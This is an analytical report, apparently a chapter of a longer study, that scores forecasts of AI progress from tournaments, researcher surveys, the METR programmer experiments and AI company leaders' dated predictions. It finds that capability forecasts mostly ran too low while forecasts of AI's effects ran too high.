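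Public track records may also make forecasters more careful. Blankespoor and colleagues found that sponsors who had set up only one SPAC missed their forecasts by larger percentages than those who had set up several. Repeat sponsors may have more experience, but they also have a reputation to protect. Rogers and Stocken describe a model by Stocken in which a manager who forecasts repeatedly is almost always truthful if the manager cares enough about the future, outsiders judge the forecasts over a long enough period, and later financial accounts are good enough to check the forecasts against.

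## Expert forecasts of AI progress scored in tournaments and experiments

Few medical AI vendors have made enough dated forecasts to have a track record. Professional forecasters and AI researchers have made many more, in tournaments and surveys where organisers fixed the questions in advance and checked the answers later. Most questions were about capability, usually the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Forecasts of these scores have mostly been too low.

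### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and progress in related technologies. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier scored tournaments. The rest were domain experts, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, and most participants spent dozens of hours participating.

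By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
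| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, these give a Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. According to Gizmodo, the experts had expected it in 2030, but it came about three years after the forecast instead of eight, a lateness ratio of roughly 0.4.

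All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so they were not independent tests. If they had been independent and the superforecasters well calibrated, the chance of all four results happening would have been about one in 32,000. If a single fast trend would have produced all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least expected result. Even 2.3% is low enough to suggest a real error.

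Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, and both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

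The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. One likely reason is that an AI company can raise a test score largely by its own efforts, while removing carbon dioxide takes investors, sites and finished plants. Medical AI is closer to carbon removal in this respect.

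Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though still no better than extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risks, so it can't show whose views on those risks are right.

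Earlier contests had similar results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. The forecasters, who included superforecasters, predicted a best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher. Steinhardt published his own forecast for 2023, and that year's results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The other forecasters were again too low. Steinhardt may have learned more from the first miss than they did.

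Before 2021 the bias was much less clear. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions with known answers, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. Underestimating AI progress is therefore a pattern of the past five years or so, and it could reverse if progress slows.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a high-school history essay. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded their answers in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one answer was outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of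 the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

Most of the early milestones involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple programs. Many of the late ones required a system to act step by step, such as when playing a game, talking to a bank's customers by phone or handling laundry.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording, and the forecasts were much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. AI had already reached some of the nine when the survey went out. For example, a program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 was that AI would not be good enough to win the tournament until 2027.

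ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The lateness ratios for those five (actual time divided by forecast time) are between 0.03 and 0.06. Researchers might have assumed that a survey about the future would list only unsolved problems, but that would not explain these five errors, because the milestones were still unmet when they answered.

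Alexander suggests that people asked when a moderately hard problem will be solved give a number of years that sounds reasonable, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if the researchers had been predicting fixed dates, and moved six years if they had been repeating the same number of years. The good 2016 result therefore looks partly like luck, because "about six years" happened to be right for several tasks.

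Answers about more distant events are even less stable. In the 2016 survey, wording alone moved the median date by decades, from 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people to 2138 for machines doing so in every occupation. Wording also moved the dates by decades in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers can't have had a firm view if it changed that much in a year.

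### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey with a much shorter horizon produced better forecasts. The website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the answers. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group much more bullish than most AI researchers. The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open.

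| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
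| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.53 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 3.2 |

The FrontierMath forecast was less precise than it looks because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. People who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, and those who answered after it were about 10% too high. Measurement was also inconsistent, because OpenAI measured the starting score and Epoch AI, whose scores tend to be a little lower, measured the final one.

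Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the recent trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey also gave the best score so far as 35%, because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that to the correct score gives 72%, so the outdated score could explain about half of the error.

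An outdated figure explains only part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Respondents were wrong to doubt that AI could give a novice much help with making a weapon.

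Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, but only 58% did for revenue. Respondents probably did better on the benchmarks because they could look up each test's past scores, while they had less data on revenue.

### Who was furthest off

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published by the writer Benjamin Todd in October 2026, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were his own from March 2025 and those from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had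 been slightly too optimistic. He found that developments the company heads expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Their lateness ratio was therefore between 1 and 3, which overlaps with the range for the medical forecasts.

The table gives his main examples. For dates still to come, the ratio is a maximum, because the observed figure will probably rise.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Observed | Overshoot ratio |
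|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | At most 0.34 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | At most 0.43 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 4% | 5.7% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | At most 0.90 |
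| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38bn | About $65bn | 0.58 |

Todd made the first two forecasts in August 2025, when he already expected faster progress than most of the panel. His FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the one AI Digest's respondents had given some months earlier for the end of 2025. The gap between these two well-informed groups is larger than the margin of error either would probably have given.

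Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solved the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The lateness ratio, the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, was about 0.06. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

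His method is informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the conclusion supports his argument, which he has made since early 2025, that very advanced AI could arrive soon. But he includes his own failures, and the biggest errors are too large for his selection to explain. A better reason for caution is that all these forecasts cover the same 18 months of unusually fast progress.

*2025 in AI predictions*, which checks a collection of public predictions each year, found instead that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI's abilities. Both results can be true, because people who expect little to happen seldom publish predictions, whereas a survey panel includes them. A collection of bold public statements will therefore look too optimistic even when the typical expert is too cautious.

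In spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Forecasters who have fully absorbed the evidence should be about as likely to revise down as up, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters are adjusting too slowly.

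Superforecasters were less cautious about AI progress in their own field. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports their median forecast that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in making it. Even if AI has only matched superforecasters and not yet beaten them, the public's forecast of 2033 already looks too late.

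### Programmers who expected to work faster

Test scores show what AI can do and revenue shows what people pay for it, but how much it helps them is harder to measure. In the best-known experiment on this, forecasts were too optimistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

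Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reports that the programmers had expected AI to save them time. They also believed that it was doing so, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), but METR estimates that tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Because they predicted the wrong direction of the effect, an overshoot ratio can't describe their error.

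These programmers had nothing to sell, knew their projects well and were forecasting their own work. American hospitals in a similar position predicted their use of AI quite accurately, but a hospital can easily see whether it has installed a program. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so experience did little to correct these programmers' belief about how AI affected their speed.

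METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR says the data are too unreliable to prove an 18% gain, though some people online reported them as proof of one.

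The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the programmer leaves out those 30 tasks, the experiment will measure no saving.

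METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but its data can't show by how much. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that programmers misjudged the tools they had then, but poor evidence about current tools.

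### Why test scores beat the forecasts and benefits fell short

Forecasts of test scores were too low partly because a low score can rise faster each year even when progress is steady. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds that a model solves a problem triple every year. Its score then goes from 2% to about 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83% over five years. Someone who saw the first rise of four points and added four more each year would forecast 22% for the fifth year. Forecasters also gave weight to older, slower trends. Todd writes that his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued.

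Companies also work directly on the benchmarks they expect buyers and journalists to look at. Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Training a model for a test is much easier than training it for ordinary work, because a test has clear instructions and automatic scoring. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, which consists of well-defined research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model with a high RE-Bench score may still be unable to do a researcher's job.

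People who judge AI's usefulness by its test scores will therefore tend to expect too much. A programmer may picture the code appearing in seconds and forget the time spent explaining the task, waiting and correcting mistakes. Students made the same kind of error when forecasting their coursework. The English trial of AI for chest X-rays similarly found quicker reports but no measurably quicker diagnoses.

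Forecasters underestimated two measures of AI adoption, AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help. Like doctors' note-writing software, most general AI tools could spread quickly once they worked well enough. Forecasters overestimated what each use would achieve, but Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

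## AI company leaders' dated predictions and what happened

The forecasters in those surveys and tournaments answered carefully worded questions written by others. Lab leaders, the heads and founders of the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly make their predictions in interviews, blog posts and livestreams. Few leaders define their terms, and news reports often drop the hedges, so their exact words matter.

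The table covers eleven predictions by lab leaders and other well-known insiders that have come due or will by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made his two predictions about code at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in *Reflections* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported OpenAI's research goal, and Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's earlier remark about revenue. The other quotations come from *2025 in AI predictions*, by the LessWrong writer jessicata.

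| Who and when | What they said | Due | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Deployment | True at Anthropic after 15–18 months, not yet true of the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, AI "may" write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Deployment | No |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Deployment | Yes, in programming |
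| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Effect | Not in general |
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Capability | No |
| Musk, 2025 | On superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Capability | Not by early December 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Capability | Yes, by OpenAI's own definition |
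| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Capability | Far exceeded |
| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), 2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year | During 2026 | Capability | Yes, at most about eight months late |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | AI working alone for "full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Capability | Yes, in tests |
| Amodei, December 2025 | "our revenue passes theirs a year from now" (OpenAI's) | December 2026 | Deployment | Yes, by August |

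### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. His phrase "what we are finding" suggests he was describing Anthropic's experience, but "the code" sounds like everyone's code, and Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as covering all the code produced. The forecast therefore needs one score for Anthropic's code and another for all code.

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code accepted into Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In October 2025, a month after Amodei's deadline, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the share at about 50%, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Anthropic's own figure was over 80% in May 2026. By September 2026 it was over 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*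 (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing to sell shares.

Anthropic would presumably have reported 90% in May if it had reached that level, so it probably got there 15 to 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had predicted at most six months, so the lateness ratio is 2.5 to 3. Redwood, which had doubted the forecast, expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which was probably also slightly too short.

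The industry was much further behind. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Even with assisted code included, the forecast was 2.1 times that estimate. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

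From May to July 2026, JetBrains, which sells programming software, asked over 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had written 47% of it, while they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). These averages add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges. Scaled to 100%, the averages are about 42% for code written by agents and about 76% for code in which AI had some part.

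These averages count every developer equally, although people who rely on agents probably produce more code. But even the heaviest users, about 31% of developers, said agents wrote 84% of their code. If that group had written nearly all the world's code, the agents' share would still have been below 90%.

Agents opened 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in March 2026 and over 40% in September (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The industry's lateness ratio was therefore at least 3 by September. If the odds that an agent opens a given pull request keep growing at the same rate, agents will open 90% of them by about October 2027, and the ratio will be about 5. A pull request that an agent opens may still contain human code, so these figures are only a rough guide.

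Part of the delay came from the models, since those available in early 2025 could not have written 90% of most companies' code. Slow adoption explains much of the rest. Developers in Japan and Britain can buy the same tools, but in the JetBrains survey, 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea let agents write over 80% of their code, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK.

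Amodei hedged his twelve-month forecast with "may", but it was wrong in March 2026, even for Anthropic. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that the forecast was wrong only because Amodei's remarks were "too facile".

Insiders also overstated how much AI was already being used. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff checked, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams", but journalists reported the first version. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Four months later Anthropic's own count was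 "more than 80%". Compared with a published count, a lab leader's remark is therefore poor evidence that their forecast came true.

### Why 90% of the code was not ten times the work

In his 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, and that their productivity would rise. He did not say it would rise tenfold, though a reader might have inferred that from the 90% figure.

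In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was over 45 times, according to the share-sale filing reported by 金融界. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, whose median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

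METR (2026) lists reasons code volume exaggerates useful work. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. People also use it for small programs they otherwise wouldn't have written, which METR suggests could be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. METR also cites Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of two.

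### Agents in the workforce

In his sentence about 2025, Altman forecast both deployment and its effects. Because "may" applies to both, the sentence could hardly have been wrong if read strictly. Most people took it as a firmer prediction, and the deployment half of that prediction came true in software. By late 2025 AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, and a few months later agents were opening a sixth of the pull requests on GitHub.

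The part of the prediction about AI's effects was less accurate. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which helps to separate the effect of the tools from general trends. Both simple assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the companies produced or the number of people they employed. With agents, code review was the obstacle, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Similarly, in English hospitals, X-ray reports came back faster, but patients still had to wait for the same CT scanners.

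The technology worked and programmers adopted it, but Altman's forecast left out the steps that come after the code is written. How late the forecast is depends on what counts as "materially", since a company whose output rose by 3% could say that its output had or had not materially changed.

In May 2026, Altman said he had expected far more jobs to have vanished by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to Small, in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was the reason. Counting such announcements as evidence for his forecast would therefore make it look more accurate than it was.

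### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, the lateness ratio is about 1.

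OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so the result needs an outside check. The company reports that agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but that people had to step in at least once during over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns also need help, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but it makes the word "automated" generous. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) describes people deciding what to do while agents work on limited pieces of the research. In August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures how much work they gave to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

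A fairer test would give the system and human interns the same research tasks and the same supervision. Until someone does this, the forecast is best counted as probably met. It was also partly a plan, and OpenAI could direct its own staff and computers towards meeting it, much as IBM could train Watson on more types of cancer.

### Musk's moving date

In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

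The 2024 prediction failed mainly because the technology wasn't good enough, although its wording leaves room for argument, since chatbots knew more facts than any one person well before 2025. Jessicata rated it "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk's 2025 definition removes most of the ambiguity. OpenAI's own data are strong evidence that the prediction hadn't come true in 2026 either, since people still had to help its best agents through a day's research. By December 2026 the prediction's lateness ratio was at least 1.5.

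Over one year, Musk pushed his predicted date back by a year, so it was still just as far away. The AI researchers Katja Grace surveyed also pushed their dates back, but more slowly. Musk became more certain after his first date began to look doubtful, going from "probably" to "for sure". If "probably" means 70% and "for sure" means 95%, a miss on the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a miss on the second gets 0.90, where higher is worse.

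### Predictions that came true or were too cautious

Predictions about specific abilities were much more accurate. Schrittwieser forecast that models would work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that in about March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take people 12 hours, and METR measured a later model at 16 hours or more. Both results come from set tasks, and a model counts as managing a given length if it succeeds about half the time. The forecast was right about capability, but OpenAI's figures on human help suggest that eight unsupervised hours were still unusual in ordinary research.

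OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was far too cautious, because its AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that September. The same result makes Schmidt's 2025 forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year roughly right. Depending on the month in which he spoke, AI was on time or up to eight months late, taking at most 1.7 times as long as he forecast.

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, also forecast in 2025 that AI would write most of the code for the company's own coding agents within 12 to 18 months. Google's share of AI-generated new code rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April 2026, so the timing was reasonable for a large technology company, though Meta's own share would be a better test. Zuckerberg's forecast was easier to meet than Amodei's similar one because it covered only his own company, required AI to write only "most" of the code,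 and allowed two to six times as long.

### Revenue projections

Anthropic's projections of its own sales are the clearest deployment forecasts from any lab, because each one has an amount and a date. They are projections of run rate, the revenue a company would make in a year if its current pace of sales continued. The October 2025 projections come from Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025), and the one from about 1 June 2026 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). The results for July and October 2026 come from Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies.

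| Projection made | Date due | Projected run rate | Result | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | End of 2025 | $9bn | Over $9bn by January 2026 | About 1.0 |
| October 2025 | End of 2026 | $20bn–$26bn | $80bn in October 2026 | At most 0.25–0.33 |
| About 1 June 2026 | End of July 2026 | Over $50bn | $65bn in July | 0.77 |

Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the company reached the top of its projected range for the end of the year within about seven months of making the projection. It had allowed more than 14 months, so the lateness ratio was at most 0.5.

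Anthropic's published accounts support these run rates, although a run rate can overstate a company's revenue if it is based on one good month. The company took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $68 billion a year, which is between the July and October run rates. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, about half the year-end run rate, because most of the growth came late in the year.

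In December 2025 Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion in May and that OpenAI's was over $40 billion, but warned that the companies may calculate the figures differently. By July Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, and accounting differences probably aren't large enough to erase its lead.

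Companies raising money from investors have a reason to project high sales, and those that went public through SPACs projected far more than they achieved. Anthropic's most important projection was too low. It may have chosen numbers it was sure to beat, since investors punish a company that falls short just before it lists its shares. It may also have failed, as most outside forecasters did, to foresee how fast customers would adopt coding agents.

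### Two published scorecards

In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025. One came true, one was partly right, and nine were false, mostly false, or probably false. In eight of those nine, the forecaster had expected too much from AI.

Jessicata calls this a convenience sample, weighted towards people who make bold predictions. It is also of limited use for judging lab leaders, because only two of the eleven predictions, Musk's and Amodei's, came from them. Most of the others came from researchers, start-up founders and anonymous social media accounts.

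The measure used for grading is also debatable. Jessicata marked Amodei's prediction "false in the relevant sense" and ruled out counting lines of code, but a commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of how much code there is. The prediction was false for September 2025 by any reasonable measure. In a closer case, though, a judge who picks the measure after the deadline can change the result. Anthropic's 90% in September 2026 is such a case, because it holds for code volume but may not hold for useful work.

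Grading a forecast simply as false also leaves out how wrong it was. In 2024 Aidan McLau, who writes about AI on social media, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. AI solved one nine months after that deadline, decades earlier than the typical AI researcher had expected. McLau's forecast is graded false, as is a claim that one AI product would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

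Redwood Research scored Amodei's prediction more carefully by estimating the probability his wording implied. If "three to six months" meant a 50% chance by 4.5 months, it meant roughly a 65% chance by six. A miss at 65% gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but much better than the score for a confident miss.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, uses a stricter procedure for its own forecasts. Each forecast has a deadline of about a year, and its wording isn't changed afterwards. The following year's report grades it and explains the grade. The report rates 33 of its 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

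The hit rate depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. It is 48% if they count as misses, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count as hits. For the 2025 forecasts, the rate ranges from 20% to 70% because five of the ten were partial. The paper advises readers to treat partial grades with suspicion, since its own authors assign them.

Even if every forecast were graded perfectly, the hit rate would be weak evidence of skill, because the forecasts have no probabilities. A 48% success rate is impressive for events with a 20% chance of happening and poor for events with a 70% chance. The forecasters say that most of their forecasts are of unlikely events. But they choose which events to forecast, and readers have no independent estimate of the odds.

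Counting partial hits as half, the forecasts were right about 75% of the time on what AI companies would do and how people would adopt their products, but 38% of the time on investment and on geopolitics. This fits the idea that insiders know their own industry best, but the samples are tiny. A gap that large between the ten industry forecasts and the eight on the other two topics would arise by chance about one time in seven. Chance is an even more likely explanation because these were the best and worst of nine topics.

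The State of AI Report says its missed predictions were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 it forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but the forecast had clearly come true by 2022, after up to four times the predicted period. Its 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also missed its deadline and came true later. For planning, the length of these delays is more useful than the grades.

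### Whether the errors follow the medical pattern

Four of the six capability forecasts in the table of lab leaders' statements came true close to their dates or earlier, and the other two were Musk's. Two of the four deployment forecasts came true. The one forecast about AI's effects mostly failed, and Altman has said his expectations about jobs were also too high. Medical forecasts followed the same pattern, with those about AI's effects falling furthest short. These counts are too small to prove anything, especially as the predictions attracted attention for different reasons, but they are consistent with Todd's finding that what company heads expected in six months took six to 18 months.

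The main difference from medicine is that Anthropic's revenue forecast was too low, not too high. Signify's forecasts of medical imaging sales were 1.2 to 3.1 times the later figures, while Anthropic's projection for 2026 was at most a third of the revenue it achieved. Coding tools need no regulator's clearance or billing code, and a programmer can start using one the same day.

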